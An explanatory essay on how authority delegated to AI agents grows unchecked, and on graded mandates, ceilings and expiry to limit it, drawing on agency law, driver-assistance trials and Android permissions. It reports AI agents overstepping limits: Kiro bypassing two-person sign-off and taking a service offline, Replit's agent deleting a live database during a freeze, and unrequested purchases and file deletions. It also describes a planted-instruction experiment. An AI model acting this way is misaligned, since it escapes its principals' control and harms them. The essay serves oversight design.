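# How the authority given to AI agents expands, and graded mandates to limit it

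## Delegated authority and how it grows

Delegation means giving someone a task together with some authority to carry it out. A company may delegate buying to a purchasing clerk, and an elderly parent may let a daughter sign their cheques. The person or organisation that delegates is the principal, and whoever acts on their behalf is the agent. People now also delegate to AI agents, software that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation is more than splitting a job into parts. It also transfers authority and responsibility, so someone has to answer for the outcome.

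The vocabulary of delegated authority comes largely from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard statement of US agency law, says that an agency relationship exists when a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not agree to anything. Rules written for human agents therefore apply to AI agents only by analogy.

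A mandate is a recorded grant of authority that sets out what an agent may do, within what limits and for how long. It is separate from technical control of the agent. Ferreira (2026) notes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that a vendor may run an agent and be able to switch it off while the customer holds the mandate. Ferreira also warns that an agent that stays with its principal continuously without an explicit mandate can drift toward unbounded autonomy.

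Suppose a couple connect an AI agent to their email in January and ask for a daily summary. In February it drafts replies. In March they connect their bank account so it can match invoices to payments, and in April it starts proposing bill payments, and they approve each one on a phone. By July it pays the electricity company, the dentist and a roofing contractor, and since May neither of them has looked at a payment before it left the account. They chose some of these changes, but others happened without a decision.

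### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) gives the standard account of how control can shift without a formal transfer. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, an agent proposes a project to a principal, who can always overrule the proposal, and each can put effort into learning what the available projects are worth. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing without that information could turn out much worse, and the agent then has real authority without any formal authority.

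Several conditions shift real authority toward the agent. A principal with too many subordinates cannot study each proposal. An urgent decision leaves little time to investigate. When several principals share the benefit, each may leave the checking to the others. For example, a couple with a joint account may each assume the other is checking the agent's payments. In July they still hold every formal right they held in January: they can refuse a payment, disconnect the bank or delete the agent. But the agent now has most of the real authority over their bills.

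The shift is harder to measure than to describe. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents, but note that the count misleads when agents hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. If a household has refused no payments since May, its agent may be very good, or the household may have stopped reading the payment requests.

### Five routes of growth

The principal can widen the grant, as the couple did in March when they connected the bank account. Even a deliberate step can grant more than intended, depending on the credential's scope, which is the set of resources and operations it allows its holder to use. If the bank connection's scope covers payments as well as statements, the agent can make payments even if the couple didn't intend that.

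An agent's authority can also grow because the principal stops reviewing its actions. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse one action before it happens, and it protects only a principal who reads it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents and lists becoming a rubber stamp among the ways an approval step fails. Courts have long had to decide what a principal's silence means when the agent is human. In a dispute over mortgage payments made in 1866, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agent's appointment and its limits may follow from the agent's acts and the principal's recognition of, or acquiescence in, those acts.

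A principal can acquiesce only in acts it knows about, however. In *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (Butler, 1937), a local insurance agent told a wholesaler that cover against theft by a new employee was already in force, although his power of attorney did not extend to such cover. The employee worked for a week and vanished with the collections and a car. The wholesaler argued that the agent had been giving such temporary cover for ten years. The Arkansas Supreme Court accepted that acquiescence in a series of acts indicates authority for similar acts in future, but it found no adequate evidence that the insurer's side had known of the practice, and the insurer won. By analogy, a couple who receive a notice of every payment and never object are in a weaker position than a couple who never heard of the payments.

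Standing permissions also remain in force until someone withdraws them, and few people do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, observes that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually with no mechanism to detect this. Wang and colleagues classify 44 incidents as "overextension of delegated authority". In one of them, from December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. That access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes, and Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

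*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures excess authority by counting the permissions an agent holds but does not need at each step of a task. In its simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the principal grants all three permissions at the start, the agent holds two it does not need at every step, for a total of six. If the principal grants each permission when the agent first needs it and never revokes it, the surplus is zero, then one, then two, for a total of three. In both cases, all three permissions remain active after the task ends. If each permission expires with its step, the surplus is zero. Yu and colleagues also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, on an email task and planted an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The message was sent in all nine runs with lasting permissions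 and in none of the three with expiring ones. The comparison favored the expiring scheme, because the experimenters specified exactly which permission each step required. Permissions also accumulate through ordinary use. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reports that after 64 routine tasks, saved approvals let one coding agent run 84 percent of the actions that would have required approval on a fresh installation.

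A provider can expand an agent's authority by changing a default, without any action by the principal. If an update in June replaces "ask before every payment" with "ask before payments over $100", the couple's agent can make payments of $100 or less in July without asking, a power neither of them gave it. A new model or tool can have a similar effect even if every setting stays the same, because the principal evaluated a different agent from the one now using the permission. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that each grant list the kinds of change it survives. Any other change would suspend the grant, even if the agent's next action were small.

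Finally, the agent may read its instructions broadly. People instruct AI agents in loose everyday language, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that this gives the agents considerable discretion over how to do the task. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. Wang and colleagues class that purchase as a boundary violation, the most common of their twelve failure types, with 261 incidents. Their counts include only incidents that people reported, so they cannot show how often such failures happen in use.

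Experiments give a rough idea of how often agents exceed their authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and recorded actions nobody had requested, such as deleting unrelated files. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0.0 percent of the paired scenarios when the prompt stated the authorised scope, and in 17.1 percent when it did not. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that covers the study, reports that the test comprised 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs across four products, and that the product that asks before continuing had substantially lower rates. Stating the scope therefore helps a good deal, but the text alone cannot stop an agent from exceeding it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database during an explicit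 freeze on changes, and they conclude that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions.

### Earned trust and authority creep

Checking an agent less can be sensible. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who finds out for herself what her options are worth gains (1 − αe)B over one who defers to the agent. B is the value of her best option, e is the probability that the agent knows what the options are worth, and α is the share of B she gets on average when the agent picks the option it prefers. If B is $100 and α is 0.9, finding out is worth $55 when the agent is informed half the time and $14.50 when it is informed 95 percent of the time. A rational principal stops checking once the time and attention it takes are worth more to her than the gain.

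The result assumes that α is positive, meaning that deferring is on average better than doing nothing. That is reasonable for a division manager with a pet project, but not for an agent that pays a forged invoice it received by email. The principal also has to know α and e, and a couple who no longer look at payments aren't collecting the evidence they would need to estimate either.

Authority creep occurs when an agent comes to do more unchecked without anyone weighing the evidence and risk and deciding to allow it. Trust is earned when someone does make that decision, with evidence about the action in question. Six months of accurate email summaries are poor evidence that the agent will resist a forged invoice. A reduction in review can also be earned this way, for example if the couple compare three months of payments with their bank statements and then choose to check one payment in ten.

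Zhang and Zhang add that a system may expand authority based on performance only if the principal has also set a ceiling that performance cannot change. Below the ceiling, authority can shrink at any time and grow when specified evidence arrives. Exceeding the ceiling requires a new grant from the principal. The couple might set a ceiling of $300 a month for four named companies, start with the electricity bill alone, and add the others as the statements prove accurate. The ceiling is fixed because test results and task histories often come from the same session that would gain authority from them. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if an outside monitor that the agent cannot alter sees every relevant action and judges its effects correctly. The proof does not cover whether the couple wanted a given payment under the ceiling.

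It should also be possible to reduce an agent's authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that authority can become inappropriate even if the agent doesn't change. For example, automatic payments that made sense for the couple in April may no longer make sense if one of them loses a job in August.

### Ways to grade authority

A graded mandate treats actions differently by size or kind, leaving some free, subjecting others to approval and forbidding the rest. The grading can run along several dimensions:

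- amount, such as $50 for a payment;
- kind of action, such as reading, drafting, sending or paying;
- counterparty, such as the electricity company but no new payees;
- time, such as until 31 December;
- reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo the action afterwards;
- need for approval, from none at all to a step-up check, which is an extra proof of identity or consent for an action that is larger or riskier than usual.

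*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a similar list (resource, class of action, time, budget and risk) and adds that the principal must be able to revoke the authority independently of the agent. Tomašev and colleagues give particular weight to reversibility, so drafting an email or flagging a database entry calls for less control than sending the email or deleting the database. Users seem to make a similar distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants gave it wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible and visible to outsiders. They objected more to unauthorised action than to wrong answers.

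Grading by amount is the most familiar method and the easiest to get wrong. A per-transaction limit caps a single action or payment. If the couple set a $50 limit and no other, one payment a day comes to $1,500 over a 30-day month, and one payment a minute comes to $72,000 a day, all within the limit. A fraudulent invoice for $400 goes through as eight payments of $50. The possible loss is $50 multiplied by the number of payments made before somebody notices, and the mandate doesn't limit that number.

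A cumulative limit caps the total over a period or a number of actions. An agent with a limit of $300 a month can't exceed it by spending faster or splitting the money into smaller payments. If the count restarts each calendar month, however, the agent can spend $300 on 31 July and another $300 on 1 August. A limit over any 30 consecutive days prevents that. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, state formally the general point that steps a policy allows individually can be forbidden in combination, so a mandate needs rules for whole sequences as well as for single actions. In their example, a person may draft a payment instruction and may approve payments, but may not do both in the same workflow.

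### Autonomy levels and the delegation envelope

An organisation can assign an agent an overall level instead of setting each dimension separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework published in July by staff of the oil company ExxonMobil, defines five levels of allowed autonomy. The last column of the table applies them to the couple's agent.

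| Level | The human's part | What the agent may do | Household case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the agent for each task | Carry out one bounded task | Summarises today's email on request |
| A2, "instructions on" | Makes and executes the decisions | Advise and recommend | Points out that the water bill is due |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Act with approval, or where someone can reverse or mitigate the result | Proposes a payment and waits for a yes |
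| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits beforehand | Run open-ended workflows, including irreversible steps | Pays recurring bills under a monthly ceiling |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Make and execute decisions within the policy | Chooses the household's suppliers |

Zheng and colleagues rate capability on a separate scale. A system's capability sets the highest level it can be given, and the organisation decides how far below that to keep it, based on its view of the risk. They describe two systems that the company runs one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run at A4 but runs at A3, because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could run at A3 but only advises, because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. An organisation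 can also move a system back down a level. These are the company's own examples and have no comparison group, so they show that reviewers can apply the levels, but not whether the levels prevent accidents. The couple's agent moved, without anyone choosing the new level, from A3 in April to something like A4 in July, though without the monthly ceiling.

Armesto and Kolb analyse delegation at the level of single actions. They define a delegation envelope as the range of actions that the principal has authorised in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and escalates or abstains outside it. In their example, an agent that rebooks business travel may place a hold on a domestic fare in the same cabin if the price difference is at most $200. It asks about increases near that cap, and it may not buy a ticket or handle an international trip without approval.

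Often an agent cannot be sure which side of the line an action falls on, and for such cases Armesto and Kolb give a rule that depends on risk. An action is inside the envelope only if

probability that all four conditions hold ≥ threshold for an action of that severity.

The conditions are that the agent has understood the request, relies on admissible evidence, follows a permitted procedure and has the authority to act. The required certainty never falls as severity rises. Suppose the couple require 80 percent certainty for a draft email and 99 percent for a payment. If the agent is 97 percent sure of each condition, and the four are independent, it is about 89 percent sure of all of them (0.97⁴), so it may write the draft but must ask before paying.

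Armesto and Kolb present this as a framework and report no experiments. Its weak point is the source of the probability. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so an agent that has misread a request may still be very sure that it understood. A fixed $200 cap avoids this problem because software outside the agent can check it.

### Six questions for judging a template

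Companies, banks and courts limited the authority of human agents long before AI agents existed, and their methods might also work for AI agents. Six questions help to judge each method.

1. What does it limit? A ceiling on amount does nothing about a damaging email. If the agent can pass work to other agents, the limit should follow the work. Attenuation is the rule that authority passed on can only be equal to or narrower than the authority held.
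2. Who enforces it? A bank that refuses a payment enforces a limit. A sentence in the agent's instructions depends on the agent.
3. Does it cap the total? Without a cumulative limit, the number of actions is open, and software can act very often.
4. Does it expire? A grant with an end date lapses through neglect, while a standing permission survives through neglect.
5. Who can raise it, and on what evidence? The answer should name someone other than the agent, and evidence that the agent did not produce alone.
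6. Who bears the loss? Cancelling a mandate may not settle this. Under the American Law Institute's rules, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. A couple who disconnect their agent without telling the roofing contractor could, if courts extend the rule to software, still owe for the roof.

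## How drivers' supervision changes with weeks of driver assistance

The couple stopped reading payment requests at some point in May, but they kept no record of how that happened. Driver assistance offers better evidence, because researchers lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed the same people before and after they got used to the automation. The drivers' formal authority did not change during the month. They always had to supervise the car and could take over at any moment. The films therefore show, largely in isolation, one way an agent's authority grows, in which the principal keeps every right but checks less.

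### What the driver still has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car fully drives itself. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a set distance behind the car ahead, is Level 1. At Level 2, called partial automation, the car also steers continuously to stay in the middle of its lane.

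The driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road the whole time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that studies road safety, explains why in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020): Level 2 systems have trouble with many common road features, yet they often steer well enough that a driver easily loses focus.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

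*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the longer drivers used Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually. IIHS ran the trial with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between November 2016 and June 2017, ten volunteers around Boston each spent four weeks driving a Volvo S90, fitted with cameras and sensors, as if it were their own.

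IIHS has revised the best-known figure from this trial. It first announced that drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. After finding errors in how analysts had coded the video, it raised the figure to 17 and described it as a comparison with the start of the month. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same ten drivers in *Rinse and repeat*, where the 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in weeks 3 and 4. The drivers' odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist were about 9.6 times as high in those weeks as in their first two weeks using it.

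*Rinse and repeat* adds 19 drivers who borrowed the same two cars later, up to May 2019. By then, Volvo dealers had updated the software twice during routine maintenance, without a request from the project. The 2017 update kept the steering active where it used to drop out, such as in tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. The 2018 update made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. For each second of usable highway video, analysts noted whether the driver had both hands off the wheel. They also noted side activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming. Each cell in the table gives the figure for weeks 1–2, then weeks 3–4.

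| Drivers | Hours on Pilot Assist | Side activity, Pilot Assist | Side activity, manual driving | Both hands off, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software (10) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 0.5%, then 6.2% |
| Better steering (10) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 0.1%, then 0.0% |
| Better steering and stronger warnings (9) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

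Drivers with the original software more than tripled their side activities while using Pilot Assist, and texting and other phone handling rose from 1.3 to 6.3 percent of the time. Drivers with only the steering update also more than tripled their side activities, but the increase came from eating and grooming. They used phones and controls less than before and almost never let go of the wheel. Drivers with both updates spent about a third of the time on side activities from the beginning, and that share barely changed.

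These percentages are based on small amounts of driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten drivers with the original software together produced one hour of usable Pilot Assist video. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of that hour, which is less than four minutes, up from about half a minute in the first two weeks. One or two bold drivers could account for that rise, and the confidence interval around the figure of 17 runs from 3.4 to 88. The nine drivers with both updates supplied 26 hours, more than four times as much as the other twenty people together. Their footage is better evidence of a high level of distraction than of a gradual increase. Even so, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant for them only in the first two weeks, partly because their manual driving also became more distracted over the month.

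It is uncertain why these nine people relaxed so early. The researchers had recruited them because they drove a lot on highways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas earlier volunteers had heard more about its limits. Their cars also steered without interruption in more places. Each time the older software stopped steering, the driver had to take part again, so the improved software also removed some occasions for supervising it. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences. The comparison uses two-week blocks, so it would also miss a change within the first few days.

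Drivers also used automation somewhat less in the second half of the month. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some people tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up, so that people who trusted it make up a larger share of the later footage. Studies of long-term users of an AI agent will have the same problem, because people whom the agent disappointed will have stopped using it.

More evidence supports a difference between assisted and manual driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. People were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when partial automation was on. Their mental workload was about the same as in manual driving, although individual studies disagree. Drivers who hand over the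 steering and supervise properly may therefore save little mental effort, which gives them a reason to supervise less. But a comparison of two driving modes cannot show whether supervision declines over time.

### Why people watch reliable automation less

Psychologists call this decline in monitoring "automation complacency". Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, explains it mainly in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

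Practice may fail to improve drivers' supervision. Suppose Pilot Assist needs a correction on one highway trip in 500. On the other 499, a driver who reads messages arrives safely, just like one who watches closely, and has also read the messages. Each of these trips makes looking away seem harmless, and more practice means more of them. The couple with the payment agent are in a similar position after 200 correct payments. They could stop checking its requests without believing that it is infallible, simply because they have dinner to cook and the last 200 requests were fine.

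Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias as a related problem with overlapping causes. People using an imperfect decision aid may miss problems it doesn't flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent this, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. A warning at sign-up to "review every payment carefully" is therefore a weak safeguard, and may remain weak even with a second account holder.

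Watching less can be reasonable. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal rationally checks less as her agent becomes better informed. Similarly, a driver who eats a sandwich while the car steers should, other things equal, be safer than one who eats it while steering. Reagan and colleagues accept that argument but note that nobody has demonstrated the benefit, and that drivers may cancel it by eating at the wheel more often. They consider it unclear whether people are safer with partial automation than without it. The drivers in these trials also could not calculate how much watching was sensible, because they had no failure rate to work from, only a few weeks in which little went wrong.

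Handing more work to automation tends to worsen people's performance when the automation fails. Researchers pooled 18 experiments, most of them with students, that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. The degree rises as the machine moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out, or does more of the work at any of these stages. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 while everything worked and −0.34 after a breakdown, when people had to do the main task by hand again. People also tended to lose track of the situation as the degree rose.

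The trade-off was much steeper in the experiments that spanned the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. The correlations were +0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure rests on six experiments at most. For the couple, this is the boundary between an agent that reports that the water bill is due and one that decides to pay it. If they still choose which bills to pay, they are more likely to know what is in the account when the agent fails. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems can behave unpredictably. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a household or a company.

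### Reminders and lockouts

No car can observe attention directly, so manufacturers monitor something else, usually the driver's hands or eyes. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to that kind of monitoring. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot in these cars checked for hands with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. When the sensor registered nothing for a while, the car went through a sequence:

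1. a small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, for up to about 15 seconds;
2. a red icon, faster flashing and one short tone, for up to about 10 seconds;
3. two short tones;
4. a continuous tone, while the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

A driver could end the reminder by nudging the wheel, toggling a dial on it or pressing a stalk. The sequence sometimes skipped stages, depending on the driver and the road.

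Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, 98 percent of which never escalated beyond the initial grey icon. Between week 1 and week 4, the rate of these initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated reminders fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned roughly how long they could ignore the road before a reminder escalated, and they took more breaks of about that length.

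Mueller and colleagues examined video of each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. Between week 1 and week 4, the share of this time that drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points around initial reminders. The shares spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but by week 4 they let go again about a second sooner.

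These figures cover only the moments around reminders, so they don't measure how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. The analysts also had no eye data for about a third of the initial reminders, because of darkness, sunglasses and other problems. The drivers were learning an unfamiliar car at the same time as Autopilot, and none of them drove a version without reminders for comparison. But the pattern fits drivers who had learned what the system required. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

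The sensor was a poor measure of whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In about half of the initial reminders with clear enough video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough to register. On 126 occasions, a driver silenced a reminder by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. An approval prompt has a similar weakness, because a tap on "approve" shows only that somebody touched the phone. A couple who receive forty requests a month can learn to clear them as quickly as these drivers cleared the grey icon.

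Lockouts seem to have had more effect than warnings, though the evidence is thin. Four drivers reached a lockout a total of 16 times, with nine in week 1, four in week 2, two in week 3 and one in week 4. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and withdrawing the feature deters serious misuse. However, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects that person's behavior. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within about two seconds. They may not have seen or understood the notice, but without a lockout they could have kept using Autopilot as before.

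A Tesla lockout reduces the automation's authority because of evidence about the supervisor, whereas in Zhang and Zhang's scheme for AI agents, authority below the ceiling depends on evidence about the agent. The car withdraws the automation because the driver has stopped watching, even if the steering has been faultless. Similarly, if the couple approved ten payments in a row within a second each, the bank could suspend a payment agent's automatic payments until one of them had gone through the list. Mueller and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, refinements for cars that would also suit such a rule, including earlier escalation and a shorter sequence for someone who keeps triggering reminders.

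### A recall, then looser monitoring

Regulators can require stronger safeguards after a product is on the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in the United States, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update with more warnings. According to CarExpert, NHTSA later found that some of the changes applied only if drivers opted in, and that drivers could reverse them.

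The Autopilot trial predates that recall. The cars in it already had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention. Tesla now uses the camera to track the driver's eyes, so a knee on the wheel is less likely to satisfy the system. In late 2025, however, Tesla appears to have relaxed this monitoring for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable system, which remains Level 2. Electrek reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in November that the company would allow texting at the wheel within "a month or two", after looking at safety statistics. According to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive*, an owner posted in December that the latest version gave no warning when they looked at a phone, and asked whether texting was now possible. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." This exchange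 does not establish how long a driver may look away, or in what traffic.

Safety experts told Fortune (2025) that texting at the wheel is still illegal. Montana is the only state without a ban, and EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) adds that the driver, not Tesla, is legally liable. EVXL also reports that five attention violations can lead to a suspension of FSD, so Tesla had kept a form of lockout. Supervision was still in dispute in September 2026, when a House Democrat called on the US auto safety agency to act against misuse of Autopilot and FSD (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

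It is unclear whether this was earned trust or authority creep. Tesla did make a decision, and Musk said the company would consult evidence first. But its customers carried the legal risk, and a driver who installed the update may not have weighed that risk at all. Crash statistics from a period of strict monitoring also measure the software together with a driver who had to keep looking up. They leave out the accidents that an attentive driver prevented, so they cannot show how the software performs with a driver who is texting. The couple would make the same mistake if they stopped checking payments because none had gone wrong while they were checking, without first counting the errors they had caught.

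### Where the comparison with AI agents stops

A household AI agent should be easier to supervise than a car because most of what it does can wait. The couple can hold a payment until they have reviewed it in the evening, with the invoice in front of them. Driving carries continuous risk, and no one can approve each steering movement beforehand. A car at highway speed covers about 30 metres in a second, so the driver must notice a problem almost at once.

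In other respects the driver has the advantage, because the driver can see the car drift out of its lane and has their own safety at stake. A payment to a forged account looks the same on a bank statement as a genuine one, and the couple may not notice until the real roofer sends a reminder. People who review a coding agent's commands also catch fewer dangerous ones as a session goes on, but the driving trials can't show how fast checking declines for payments or emails.

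The largest difference between driver assistance and an AI agent is that the car's task stays fixed. After a month, Pilot Assist still only steered and kept its distance. The couple's agent went from summarising email to paying contractors over about the same months in which they stopped checking its actions. Suppose they once reviewed all ten of its actions in a month and now review one in ten. Nine would go unchecked if the agent still took ten actions a month, but if it now takes a hundred, ninety go unchecked, and some of those are payments instead of summaries.

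## Phone app permissions, habitual consent and automatic expiry

A phone app can take on new tasks after its user has accepted it, which a driver-assistance system rarely does. Phone permissions are also a simple graded mandate that billions of people have used. Android, Google's phone operating system, lets apps take low-risk actions freely, asks the user about sensitive ones, and reserves some powers for the phone's maker. Since 2008, Google has made several changes to how and when Android asks for permission, and researchers have measured how people respond.

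### One list before installation

Early versions of Android used install-time permissions. The developer listed the permissions the app requested, Android showed the sensitive ones on the last page before installation, and the user either accepted the whole list or did not install the app. As Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012) explain in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, the app then held those permissions until the user removed it.

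Few people read an app's permissions when they install it. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. The proportion was similar in the observed group, where four of the 24 people who had installed an app before without help looked at the permissions. Another ten knew about the permissions but didn't look, and the remaining ten didn't know the page listed any. Two of the people who didn't know thought the page contained legal terms.

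Understanding was worse. The survey asked each person what three randomly chosen permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers were at least partly correct. Some of the confusion came from Android's labels. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

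Three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list but ignored it said, unprompted, that they used to read it. One participant had worried about apps knowing her location until so many asked for it that she stopped caring. About 90 percent of apps showed a permission warning at the time, so the page did little to help users identify dangerous apps. Still, a fifth of the observed group could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

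### Apps that ask for more

Meanwhile, apps' permission lists got longer. Wei and colleagues traced 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years and found that developers added permissions 857 times and dropped them 183 times. Changes to Android explained only 14 of the additions, so nearly all of the growth came from the developers' own choices. Two-thirds of the increases included at least one permission that Android classes as "dangerous", meaning that it gives access to personal data or sensitive phone functions.

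An app may add a permission because it added a feature that users wanted, so Wei and colleagues also checked whether apps used the permissions they requested. They found that 19.6 percent of the apps came to hold permissions they didn't use as they added new ones, and another 25.2 percent had held unused permissions from the start. Only 11.6 percent dropped their unused permissions.

The sample included only successful apps that had survived for years, but the pattern extended beyond them. Taylor and Martinovic (2016) took quarterly snapshots of Google's app store for a year and found that 13.8 percent of updated apps asked for additional dangerous permissions every three months. The couple's agent could gain permissions in the same way if its provider added a travel feature in one update and a shopping feature in the next, each with a reasonable request for access.

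### Requests at the moment of use

Android 6.0, released in 2015, introduced run-time permissions. An app now requests camera access when it first needs it, and the user can grant that but refuse access to contacts. In 2020 Android 11 added a one-time grant for location, microphone and camera, which lapses soon after the user leaves the app. Both changes help users understand what they are agreeing to. They also split one decision into several, and users who choose the one-time grant must answer the same question again when the app next needs access after the grant lapses.

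Repetition itself weakens people's responses, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues first measured it in a brain scanner as 15 people looked at computer warnings and other software images on five consecutive days. Their brain responses weakened, and the number of points their eyes rested on fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

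In the second experiment, students used their own phones to download and rank three apps a day for three working weeks, from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The store listed each app's permissions before the download. The students were told to reject any app whose permissions allowed it to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these four before starting. They knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

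The analysis covers 102 students, who saw just under five warnings a day. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87 to 55 percent. It fell from 87 to 76 percent among the others, for whom the store kept changing the warning's appearance with new colours, symbols and animations.

Part of this decline may be sensible learning, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed the apps. Such learning can't explain the 21-point gap between the groups, since both had the same harmless experience. A risky permission appeared in more than a third of the warnings, whereas a forged invoice would be much rarer among the couple's payment requests. Changing the look of a prompt helps, but even the better group was installing about a quarter of the apps it had been told to reject.

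Users of AI agents report similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 agent users questioned said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts. The sample is tiny, but the habit matters because "Always Allow" creates a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or the need to keep work moving, so it is poor evidence of growing trust.

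### Predicting what the user would say

An agent booking a flight may need a name, a birth date, a passport number and a payment card, and few people want a separate permission prompt for each. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate program that learns from a user's past answers and then answers later prompts itself.

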